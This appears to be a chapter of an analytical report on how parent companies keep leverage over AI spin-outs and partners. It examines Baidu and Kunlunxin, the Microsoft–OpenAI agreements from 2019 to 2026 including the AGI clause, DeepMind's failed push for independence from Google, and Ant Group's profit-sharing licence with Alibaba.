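Baidu's *Proposed Spin-off and Separate Listing of Kunlunxin on the Main Board* announced on 2 January 2026 that Kunlunxin had applied on 1 January to list in Hong Kong. Baidu already shared ownership with other investors and expected to keep Kunlunxin as a subsidiary after the listing. The exchange had allowed the spin-off to proceed, but its listing committee still had to approve the shares, Kunlunxin had to complete a filing with China's securities regulator, and both companies had to make a final decision. Baidu warned that the listing might not happen.

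The announcement doesn't give Baidu's percentage of the shares or the proportion of Kunlunxin's sales that go to Baidu. Kunlunxin filed its application confidentially, so the public couldn't check it for these figures at the time. Baidu said that a prospectus would contain detailed information about Kunlunxin, including its accounts, so that would be the place to look for both figures.

The share of Kunlunxin's chips that Baidu buys can affect how Kunlunxin designs them. Suppose Baidu buys 60 percent. Kunlunxin's engineers could design the next chip for Baidu's models or for the wider market. The wider market may be bigger in the long run, but without Baidu the company would immediately lose most of its revenue, so the engineers will probably design for Baidu even if Baidu doesn't ask them to. If Baidu buys 15 percent, they can treat it as one customer among several.

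Baidu asked the exchange to waive a rule that would have given its own shareholders a first chance to buy Kunlunxin's shares, partly on the grounds that the spin-off was insignificant compared with Baidu's total assets, revenue and gross profit. The exchange agreed. Kunlunxin is therefore a small part of Baidu, but it may rely on Baidu for a very large share of its business. On Emerson's account, this kind of imbalance gives one side power. The comparison slightly understates Kunlunxin's importance, because it could still be an important source of Baidu's chips while accounting for little of Baidu's revenue.

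Baidu said that a listing would help Kunlunxin win business from other customers and raise money on its own. Either would give it better alternatives to relying on Baidu. But six months later, Kuaishou gave the same reasons for separating Kling in almost the same words, including the phrase "position to negotiate and solicit more business". Lawyers probably copied the wording from earlier filings, so it is weak evidence that either parent wants its spin-out to become less dependent.

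### The five compared

In the table below, "not stated" means that the announcements and news reports discussed above don't give the term. Another document may.

| Company | Ownership | Technology | Computing | People | Customers | Disclosed exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Alphabet and outside investors; Alphabet's present stake not stated | AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind; AlphaFold 3 developed jointly | Not stated | Hassabis leads Isomorphic, chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist | Eli Lilly and Novartis, among others | Not stated |
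| Discovery Loop | Alphabet is one of many investors; stake not stated | Own software, plus a "research framework" with Google | Google, for at least the first year | Four founders from Google; shared posts not stated | Itself, at first; a few unnamed companies see early results | Not stated |
| AMI Labs | Meta is not an investor | Any licence from Meta not stated | Not stated | Founder from Meta; shared posts not stated | Not stated | Not stated; unclear whether any partnership exists |
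| Kling AI | Kuaishou to keep 68.33 percent of shares and about 54 percent of votes | Moving over from Kuaishou; any continuing licence not stated | Not stated | Cheng chairs both companies | Paying subscribers and businesses | Investors can demand repayment; Kuaishou's promise not to compete has an end date |
| Kunlunxin | Baidu subsidiary before and after the planned listing | Makes its own chips; any licence from Baidu not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Baidu's share of sales not stated | Not stated |

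Kling has by far the most detailed terms. Its exit terms protect investors who want to leave Kling, but they don't cover a separation from Kuaishou, perhaps because nobody expects one while Kuaishou holds most of the votes.

Discovery Loop is probably the best of the five for seeing how a contract affects a spin-out. Kuaishou and Baidu can control their spin-outs through their votes, Hassabis holds posts at both Isomorphic and Google, and AMI Labs may have no contract with Meta at all. Alphabet appears to be a minority investor in Discovery Loop and is known to supply its computing. If the supply terms come up for renewal in August 2027, it should be possible to see whether the lab has found a second supplier by then, and whether it has given Google anything new in return for staying.

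## Microsoft and OpenAI: a licence renegotiated from 2019 to 2026

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, not as a Microsoft spin-out. The announcement surprised Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to his team a few hours later, "Did we get called to participate?" The two companies are still a useful comparison for spin-outs because they have repeatedly renegotiated the kind of terms that Discovery Loop may have to renegotiate in 2027, and they have published much of what they agreed.

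Some of what Microsoft and OpenAI didn't publish came out when Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission and accused Microsoft of helping. GeekWire went through more than 200 documents from the case, including emails, text messages and depositions. Musk's side filed many of them to support his claims, so they are a partial record. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected his claims because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the verdict was advisory, and the jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust. The documents are therefore better evidence of what executives wrote and did than of whether any of it was improper.

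### A customer that could leave

Before 2019 neither company needed the other much. OpenAI first ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. When that contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman complained about Amazon's terms, especially on marketing, and got Microsoft to offer $50 million of computing over three years. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for much more, including 10,000 servers to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft cloud executive told Nadella that the cost made the request a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

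Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained in early 2018 that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. OpenAI could do the same work on anyone's chips, so it wasn't exposed to hold-up. Microsoft would have lost mainly publicity if OpenAI left, although Scott worried that OpenAI would move to Amazon and criticise Azure as it left.

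By June 2019 Scott wanted to invest. He had looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models and "got very, very worried". Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thought the company should build its own AI instead, but Nadella and Scott decided that OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than the alternatives.

### From preferred partner to exclusive licensee

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another $1 billion, and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product to cover its costs would mean changing its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI described AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that could reach world-expert level in more fields than any one human. The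 licensing plan therefore excluded AGI itself, which OpenAI expected to reach one day.

In 2019, Microsoft didn't yet have a right to any particular model. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the lab had "the option but not the obligation" to license a given technology. Microsoft (2019) called the partnership "multiyear" without giving an end date. OpenAI didn't mention a revenue share or access to its research methods in its statement.

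The statement also leaves out Microsoft's effective veto over major decisions, which turned out to be one of its most valuable rights. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, investors had to approve "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of investors, weighted by how much each had invested. Microsoft had invested 85 percent of the total, so no majority was possible without it.

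Fourteen months later OpenAI licensed GPT-3, then its largest language model, to Microsoft. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive. OpenAI (2020) didn't use that word, and stressed that developers would still have access through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. The exclusivity therefore seems to have prevented competitors from licensing the model itself, but not from using its output. Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". At a meeting that October, Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" the lab.

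Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in March 2021, but didn't disclose the investment until January 2023. Microsoft (2023) then announced another multibillion-dollar investment, reportedly $10 billion. Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and API services, and each company could sell the resulting technology independently. The announcement doesn't cover AGI, research access or any revenue share.

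Two years later Microsoft (2025) described a much broader licence. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and infrastructure technology in its own products until 2030, and each company paid the other a share of certain revenue. OpenAI's API ran only on Azure. It isn't clear when the licence grew from one model to nearly everything, because the companies kept the 2021 investment secret and in 2023 wrote mainly about computing.

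The cloud terms had started to loosen by then. Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, and it approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure at the same time. Microsoft's approval shows that OpenAI needed its consent, but not that OpenAI had to drop any plans to get it. The emphasis on research and training may have mattered, because permission to train elsewhere did not weaken Azure's hold on the API, and therefore on much of OpenAI's sales to other businesses.

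### Money that Microsoft had not yet promised

Some of the best evidence of Microsoft's influence concerns a revenue goal rather than a contract right. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's applied AI and partnerships in 2022, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before Microsoft made its next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati confirmed in a deposition that Altman had tied the goal to Microsoft's money. OpenAI responded by hiring more salespeople and building up its business with large companies.

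This meets most of the test for leverage. Microsoft could withhold something OpenAI needed, and OpenAI's managers knew it and acted on it. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue anyway, but in 2019 it considered building a product a distraction, so its priorities had changed.

A text exchange from mid-January 2023 is harder to interpret. Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, its new chatbot. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month, but offered to be flexible and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that sooner was best, and the paid version came out on 1 February. Altman had his own reason to hurry, because OpenAI had run out of computing capacity and was turning users away. Microsoft's investment was about a week from being announced, however, and Altman's question stands out because a company with several possible backers might not have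 consulted one of them about its own product's launch date.

### The November 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by then but had no seat on the board, and its approval rights, as the 2019 memo describes them, didn't cover the choice of chief executive. Murati called Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

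Microsoft could still offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and on Sunday night Nadella announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Matching the pay and promised shares of everyone who might come would have cost about $25 billion. Nadella testified, according to Courthouse News, that he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor such as Google.

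Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign much more believable. A researcher who left would normally have lost her unvested shares and her access to a very large computer, but Microsoft was ready to replace both. The board now risked being left in charge of a nearly empty lab. Microsoft didn't cause the revolt, because many employees were already threatening to resign on the Friday, before it had offered anything. Altman returned on the Tuesday. Nadella denied demanding his reinstatement, according to People Matters.

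Microsoft's executives also commented on who should join the new board. GeekWire reports that Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Scott's verdict on Greene was "strong, strong no", according to the version of the texts that GeekWire published later. Neither was on the board OpenAI announced. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined later.

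Microsoft didn't always get its way. Its president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked whether the others could live with it, and Summers joined the board.

Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored those views. Both points are probably true, but his views could still have had an effect. Altman was negotiating his return with the remaining directors and needed Microsoft's backing, so he had good reason not to propose anyone it strongly disliked. The texts show what Altman heard from Microsoft, but one would also need to know whether the directors had wanted Greene to establish that Microsoft's objection kept her off the board.

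Microsoft held no seats on OpenAI's board but helped choose its directors. Ciba-Geigy, by contrast, controlled the board of the drug-delivery company ALZA but couldn't direct the company's research.

### The consent OpenAI needed in 2025

The approval rights from 2019 became important when OpenAI decided to replace its "capped-profit" structure, which limited what investors could earn, with a public benefit corporation. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on deals, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board but that its approval rights covered the conversion. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's approval to go ahead.

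OpenAI also had to complete the conversion by the end of the year to secure a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank. Delay put that money at risk, whereas Microsoft could keep its existing contract if the talks failed.

Much of the negotiation concerned how much of the new company Microsoft would own. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation would generally have given Microsoft a larger share. If its capped claim on OpenAI's profits had been worth $50 billion, for example, that would have equalled 28 percent of a company worth $177 billion, but only 14 percent of one worth $353 billion. In practice, the claim's value also depended on how well OpenAI did. The companies settled on 32.5 percent, which new investment then diluted to about 27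 percent.

Microsoft's consent right is the best example in this case of a written power that gave one company leverage at a particular moment. Its value is unclear because Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and would have received a large stake in any fair conversion, so the consent right can explain only part of the 27 percent. The agreement also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. In January 2023 Smith had projected a return of $92 billion under the old structure, and the new stake was already worth about $135 billion.

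In return, the October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal and let OpenAI release open-weight models and develop products jointly with other companies. It also excluded OpenAI's planned consumer hardware from Microsoft's licence. GeekWire described the end of first refusal as a concession by Microsoft in exchange for the $250 billion of Azure purchases.

The agreement also distinguished between models and research. Microsoft could use the architecture, weights and code of OpenAI's models through 2032, but its access to confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. Models that OpenAI built only for internal use counted as research. If OpenAI kept its most capable system in-house to speed up its own work, Microsoft would eventually lose access to that system while still holding a licence to everything OpenAI sold.

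Microsoft could now try to build AGI on its own or with others, which implies that the earlier contract had prevented this. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, the new contract limited how much computing it could use to train the models. The limit was well above what the leading models of the time required, so it would only have affected later models.

### Amazon and the end of exclusivity

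Six days after signing with Microsoft, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. OpenAI was now clearly allowed to buy from Amazon, but there were still limits on what it could sell through Amazon. It could offer products on any cloud if they didn't use its API, but the API had to stay on Azure except for sales to US national security customers.

That distinction became harder to maintain when OpenAI and Amazon announced a wider partnership. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that nothing in their relationship had changed. Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which answer each request without remembering earlier ones. Any such requests from OpenAI's work with Amazon would also run on Azure. The companies added that Frontier, OpenAI's product for running AI agents, would stay on Azure.

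An agent needs to remember what it has done, so it arguably isn't stateless, but it may still work by sending a model hundreds of separate requests. Suppose an insurance company bought an agent through Amazon to process its claims. Under a strict reading of the joint statement, each self-contained request to OpenAI's model would have to travel to Microsoft's data centres and back, so Amazon would be selling a product that depended on its main competitor.

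The friendly statement may have hidden a dispute. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, says Microsoft had been considering legal action over the Amazon deal as a possible breach of contract. The April 2026 amendment made that argument unnecessary by allowing OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with both Amazon and Google by then, so the amendment partly permitted plans that were well advanced.

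If Microsoft did threaten to sue, its exclusivity right probably affected the outcome. OpenAI needed to remove the legal doubt over its $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. It kept the arrangement and got Microsoft's right changed, and Microsoft received something in exchange.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
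| Access to research methods | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI is ending transfers, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of certain revenue | None |
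| Where OpenAI may sell | API only on Azure, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Where OpenAI may buy computing | Anywhere; it commits to a further $250 billion from Azure | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner"; no change to the purchase announced |
| Role of AGI | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | The parties have dropped the clause, according to the Financial Times |

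Accounts of the April terms differ on two points. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but OpenAI and Microsoft announced a licence that runs through 2032. Their announcement is the safer source. It doesn't mention the end of research transfers, which OpenAI described to the newspaper.

### The threat in the AGI clause

For most of the partnership, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have ended Microsoft's access to future models. OpenAI defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is vague, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had been met. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

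A clause like this can be valuable to a lab even if the lab never invokes it. If Microsoft valued its access to future models at $100 billion and saw a 20 percent chance of losing that access, it should have been willing to give up as much as $20 billion to remove the clause. The clause improved OpenAI's outside option in every negotiation, even when nobody mentioned AGI.

Declaring AGI would have been risky for OpenAI, though. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI considered doing so on the strength of a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. Programming falls far short of most economically valuable work, so Microsoft would have had a strong case in court. OpenAI would also have started a dispute with the company that ran most of its computers. By late 2025 it had other suppliers, which reduced the second risk and made the threat more credible at about the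 time the two companies agreed to weaken it.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI gave an independent panel the final decision on whether AGI had been reached, and let Microsoft keep its licence to models and products even after AGI. A verdict that AGI had arrived would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The April 2026 amendment therefore looks like a trade in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity that it would have lost at AGI anyway, and secured income that would continue even if AGI arrived before 2030.

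A person familiar with Microsoft's thinking described the deal to the Financial Times in much the same way: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The source added that Microsoft no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause. The published terms support this account, though someone close to Microsoft would want the deal to look good. The terms are also fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's right to trigger the clause affected the contract even though OpenAI never used it.

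### Microsoft's own dependence

Nadella had worried about relying on OpenAI long before the clause became a public issue. In an internal email in April 2022, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had put Microsoft's software in its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft later overtook it.

Nadella told the court that investing in OpenAI had been a "one-way door". Microsoft couldn't afford to build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so its own AI teams went without one. He said the company was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and so needed access to the lab's intellectual property. On this account the broad licence protected Microsoft, much as the exclusivity clause in its contract with General Motors protected Fisher Body. Nadella was a defendant's witness with a strong incentive to present Microsoft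 as the party at risk, but he wrote his email before Musk sued.

Microsoft had recognised about $9.5 billion in revenue from the partnership by March 2025, according to Wetter's deposition. The Information (2026) put the total at more than $30 billion by May 2026, including both sales of OpenAI's technology and OpenAI's spending with Microsoft. The two figures may not count the same things, so their difference is only a rough measure of growth.

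Microsoft began seriously reducing this dependence after the October 2025 agreement freed it to pursue AGI. AFP's *Microsoft unveils AI models in push for independence from OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1, its first model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Microsoft said it built the model from scratch, without training it on competitors' outputs. Only selected customers could use the model, and it came about a year and a half after similar models from OpenAI and Google.

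A model that far behind can't replace OpenAI's best, but many of the requests that Microsoft's products send to OpenAI's models, such as summarising a meeting, probably don't need the most capable system. If Microsoft can handle half of them itself, it has less to lose from a break with OpenAI and more time to find a substitute for the rest. It also has until 2032, when the licence ends, to find one.

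### What each side paid for looser terms

The terms loosened in steps as OpenAI found other partners. Azure powered all of OpenAI's work in 2023. "Three years ago, we relied on a single compute provider," its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in early 2026. In January 2025 Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal over new capacity, which it lost that October. By April 2026 it no longer had exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's API. Over the same period OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and the company brought in SoftBank and Amazon as partners.

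The biotechnology firms in Lerner and Tsai's study also tended to renegotiate once money was easier to raise. OpenAI fits that pattern well, but it is a single case. Its growing list of suppliers was partly a result of looser terms as well as a cause of them, since OpenAI couldn't have signed with Amazon in 2023 without breaking its contract with Microsoft. ChatGPT's success more likely started the push for looser terms, by increasing OpenAI's need for computing and attracting investors who could pay for it.

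Microsoft also had less reason to insist on exclusivity than before. It owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, and the Financial Times reported that it would receive 20 percent of OpenAI's product revenue, including from sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. If a bank bought $100 million of OpenAI's services through Amazon, Microsoft would get $20 million without hosting them. Microsoft might have earned more by hosting the services on Azure, but a bank that already kept its data with Amazon might have bought another company's model rather than use Azure.

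The main uncertainty is how long those payments will last. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) relies on one unnamed source for the size of the cap. Another person told the Financial Times that the cap was probably annual, which is hard to reconcile with the "total cap" in the companies' announcement. At a 20 percent share, Microsoft would receive $38 billion once OpenAI had earned $190 billion from the products covered.

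AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. That implies payments of $135 billion without the cap, and therefore about $675 billion in sales, which would require growth far beyond 2025 levels. If OpenAI grows much more slowly, the payments may never reach the cap, and Microsoft will have given up nothing by agreeing to it. Leaked documents described in Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI’s payments to Microsoft* (2025) show that earlier payments were much smaller, at $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.8 million in the first three quarters of 2025. Neither company has confirmed those amounts, and they may already subtract what Microsoft paid OpenAI.

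In exchange for its freedom, OpenAI also gave up the AGI clause, which could have ended its payments to Microsoft early, and the 20 percent that Microsoft had paid it on sales of OpenAI's technology through Azure. Azure still has the right to get OpenAI's products first, which could delay a product designed around a feature that only Amazon offers while Microsoft decides whether to support the feature.

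The $250 billion Azure commitment is probably now the largest part of OpenAI's exit cost. It is more than six times the first Amazon contract, and OpenAI made it in the same agreement that allowed it to buy computing from anyone. The announcement includes no spending schedule or penalty for falling short. If the commitment works like an ordinary minimum commitment, OpenAI will have a strong reason to keep much of its work on Azure long after any legal duty to do so has ended.

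## Separation inside corporate groups: DeepMind, Ant Group and xAI

Microsoft could hold up OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 because a contract gave it approval rights. Google needed no contract to refuse a similar change at DeepMind, the London AI lab it bought in 2014, because it owned all the shares. Alibaba lost ownership of its payments business, now called Ant Group, but kept a large part of the profit through a licence. xAI had no parent in the usual sense. It dealt mainly with X, Tesla and SpaceX, and Elon Musk had the leading role in all of them.

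### What DeepMind got when it sold itself

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, sold to Google partly because larger companies were offering their engineers two or three times what DeepMind could pay. The journalist Parmy Olson said on the podcast Keen On America that Facebook had offered $800 million and Google $650 million. DeepMind wanted an ethics board with some independent members to have legal control of any AGI the company built. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused, and Google agreed. If those figures are right, the founders turned down an extra $150 million at least partly to get that board. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* puts Google's price at $600 million, which would raise the difference to $200 million.

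Hodson also reports that the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it put the core AGI technology under an Ethics Board. One of his sources said that all three founders sat on the board. Olson says that the board "never actually happened". Both accounts could be true if the companies signed the agreement but the board never did any work.

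Even an active board would have given DeepMind little to bargain with, because the board's main power concerned a technology that didn't exist yet. OpenAI's AGI clause also concerned future technology and still worried Microsoft, but OpenAI had its own board and could have gone to court. DeepMind would have had to sue its only shareholder, which could normally replace any directors who tried.

DeepMind's better source of leverage was its staff. Many of them felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, according to Hodson, and Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. Good publicity also helped, especially after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Hassabis also had the trust of Google's co-founder Larry Page, who let DeepMind work largely on its own. Olson says Hassabis lost this protection once Page stepped down.

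Google could make leaving expensive for DeepMind's founders and early employees because their money from the 2014 sale depended on staying long enough. One of Hodson's sources suggested that Alphabet had pushed the founders' payout date back by two years. Hassabis's shares were probably worth about £100 million.

An owner can reorganize a subsidiary without any such bargaining, as Google did in November 2018. Five days after Google announced a new health division, news came that the division would absorb DeepMind Health, which made an app that warned doctors when a patient was getting worse. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services.

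DeepMind said that everyone had agreed the merger made sense, and that hospital contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent. Employees of the health unit were angry, so they probably had not agreed. The consent requirement may have given the hospitals more power over the move than DeepMind had.

### The attempt to leave Google

Olson first reported DeepMind's wider bid for independence in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 and wrote about it again in her 2024 book, *Supremacy*. Sebastian Mallaby also covered it in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis.

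The Journal reported that the founders proposed several arrangements. One was a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The founders argued that a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI (extract in Slashdot, *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, 2021). Another was a partial spin-out (Singh, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, 2021), which would have left Google with some of the shares, whereas a nonprofit might have had no shares at all.

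In *The Race for AI Supremacy*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Olson described the plan as a "global interest corporation" that would have worked somewhat like a charity or a United Nations agency. DeepMind approached senior outsiders, such as Barack Obama and Al Gore, to sit on the corporation's ethics board. Some agreed, but Olson didn't name them.

Mallaby also describes a pledge of outside money. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards an independent DeepMind, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to allow the separation.

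These accounts mostly agree, but they differ on how much independence DeepMind wanted. Its spokesperson said in 2021 that it had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group", but a company with a billion dollars from Hoffman would probably not have been within the group. Perhaps the founders first asked for full independence and then settled for discussing less, or perhaps the spokesperson was being tactful about its owner, which had just won the dispute. Mallaby's figure of three years also looks short, since the Journal described the dispute as going on for years and ending only in April 2021, although lawyers may not have been involved throughout.

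It is also unclear whether Hassabis wanted to limit corporate power or keep his own. Mallaby told Axios that critics consider Hassabis too determined to be the person who brings AI to the world. The plan for outside directors suggests otherwise, since a founder who wanted only personal control would have little reason to recruit former politicians who could overrule him. But that depends on what powers the directors would have had. DeepMind's record on independent oversight was mixed. Mike Bracken, one of the independent reviewers on a panel for its health unit, resigned in 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying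 that members could speak publicly about their findings.

None of the accounts is fully independent. Olson's book builds on her own newspaper report, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymous, and Hassabis refused to be interviewed. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. That is the best access anyone has had, but it also gave Hassabis the most opportunity to shape the story. The Hoffman pledge is easier to believe because it is awkward for a Google executive to have in his biography.

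### Why Google said no

Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money Google had already put in, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, and at that rate Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about eighteen months.

An independent DeepMind might not have lasted long, because its main customer was also its owner. In 2017, DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and still lost £282 million. Without that income, and with the same costs, it would have lost £336 million. It might have kept some of the work as an independent company, but it would have had to negotiate for it.

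Google was therefore the obvious source of the rest of the money, and it would surely have wanted something in return. If it had agreed to cover losses at the 2019 level for ten years, at a cost of $6.6 billion, in exchange for an exclusive licence to whatever DeepMind invented, DeepMind would have had its own board but only one major funder and one route to market. OpenAI was in a similar position with Microsoft in 2023. The founders would have gained the right to decide what to research, which they mostly had already, and the chance to renegotiate later if they found other backers.

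Google had little to gain from such a deal. Its outside option, in Grossman and Hart's terms, was to keep full ownership of the technology, with no licence to negotiate. The founders could improve their position only by making Google believe that they and their researchers would otherwise leave. Microsoft's job offers made such a threat believable at OpenAI in 2023, and Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, whereas DeepMind's researchers would have had to leave their code behind. There is no record that the founders threatened to resign together, and Hassabis stayed after the talks failed.

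Demis Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that DeepMind's negotiations for independence from Google were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, roughly the opposite of what the founders had asked for. Google did allow one part of DeepMind to become a separate company that year, Isomorphic Labs.

After that, Google tied the lab more closely to the rest of the company. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to compete better with ChatGPT. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August 2026 as a senior vice president based in California, without the title of DeepMind chief executive, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

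The argument for integrating a lab more closely with its parent is that a lab with its own priorities can take longer to turn research into products. But after three years of closer integration, *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) describes DeepMind as once again trying to prove that it can keep pace. Independence therefore probably wasn't the only thing slowing Google down.

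### Ant Group: a licence that worked like shares

Ant is a payments and finance company, not an AI lab. It is relevant because its licence from Alibaba did much of what a shareholding does, and because Alibaba, which is listed in New York, had to publish the terms in its filings with the US securities regulator. Those filings are far better evidence of what the two companies agreed than anonymous accounts of a negotiation.

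Alibaba started the payment service Alipay in 2004 so that strangers could trade safely on its shopping site. By 2011 Alipay belonged to a company controlled by Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder and chairman. Ma said Alipay needed Chinese owners to get a payments licence from the central bank. Yahoo and SoftBank, the foreign companies that together owned most of Alibaba, stood to lose a valuable asset. Yahoo said the transfer had happened without the knowledge or approval of Alibaba's board. Alibaba replied that the board had discussed the change of ownership in 2009.

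Alibaba now had no shares in Alipay, but Alipay still used Alibaba's software and other technology and got most of its customers from Alibaba's sites. In July 2011 the parties agreed that Alipay would pay Alibaba 49.9 percent of its pre-tax profit for technology and services. A new agreement in 2014 lowered the rate to 37.5 percent but applied it to the whole of Ant, which by then also managed savings and made loans. Ant also reimbursed certain costs.

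The size of Ant's payment makes more sense as compensation to Alibaba's shareholders for a business they no longer owned. These percentages would be very hard to explain as the price of software alone, since Carnegie Mellon asks its spin-offs for 1 or 2 percent of sales.

The table compares the licence with the 33 percent stake that later replaced it, leaving out the reimbursed costs. It assumes that Ant earns RMB10 billion before tax and the fee, and that both companies pay tax at 25 percent. For simplicity, it also assumes that Alibaba pays no further tax on its share of Ant's profit.

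| RMB billion | 37.5 percent profit share | 33 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| Ant's profit before fee and tax | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Fee to Alibaba | 3.75 | None |
| Ant's tax | 1.56 | 2.50 |
| Ant's profit after tax | 4.69 | 7.50 |
| Alibaba's part, after tax | 2.81 | 2.48 |
| When Alibaba receives cash | At least once a year | When Ant pays a dividend |

A shareholder with 37.5 percent of Ant would also be entitled to RMB2.81 billion of the year's profit, so on these assumptions the licence earned Alibaba the same amount as a stake of that size. The licence was better in one way, because Ant's directors could choose not to pay a dividend but had to pay the fee.

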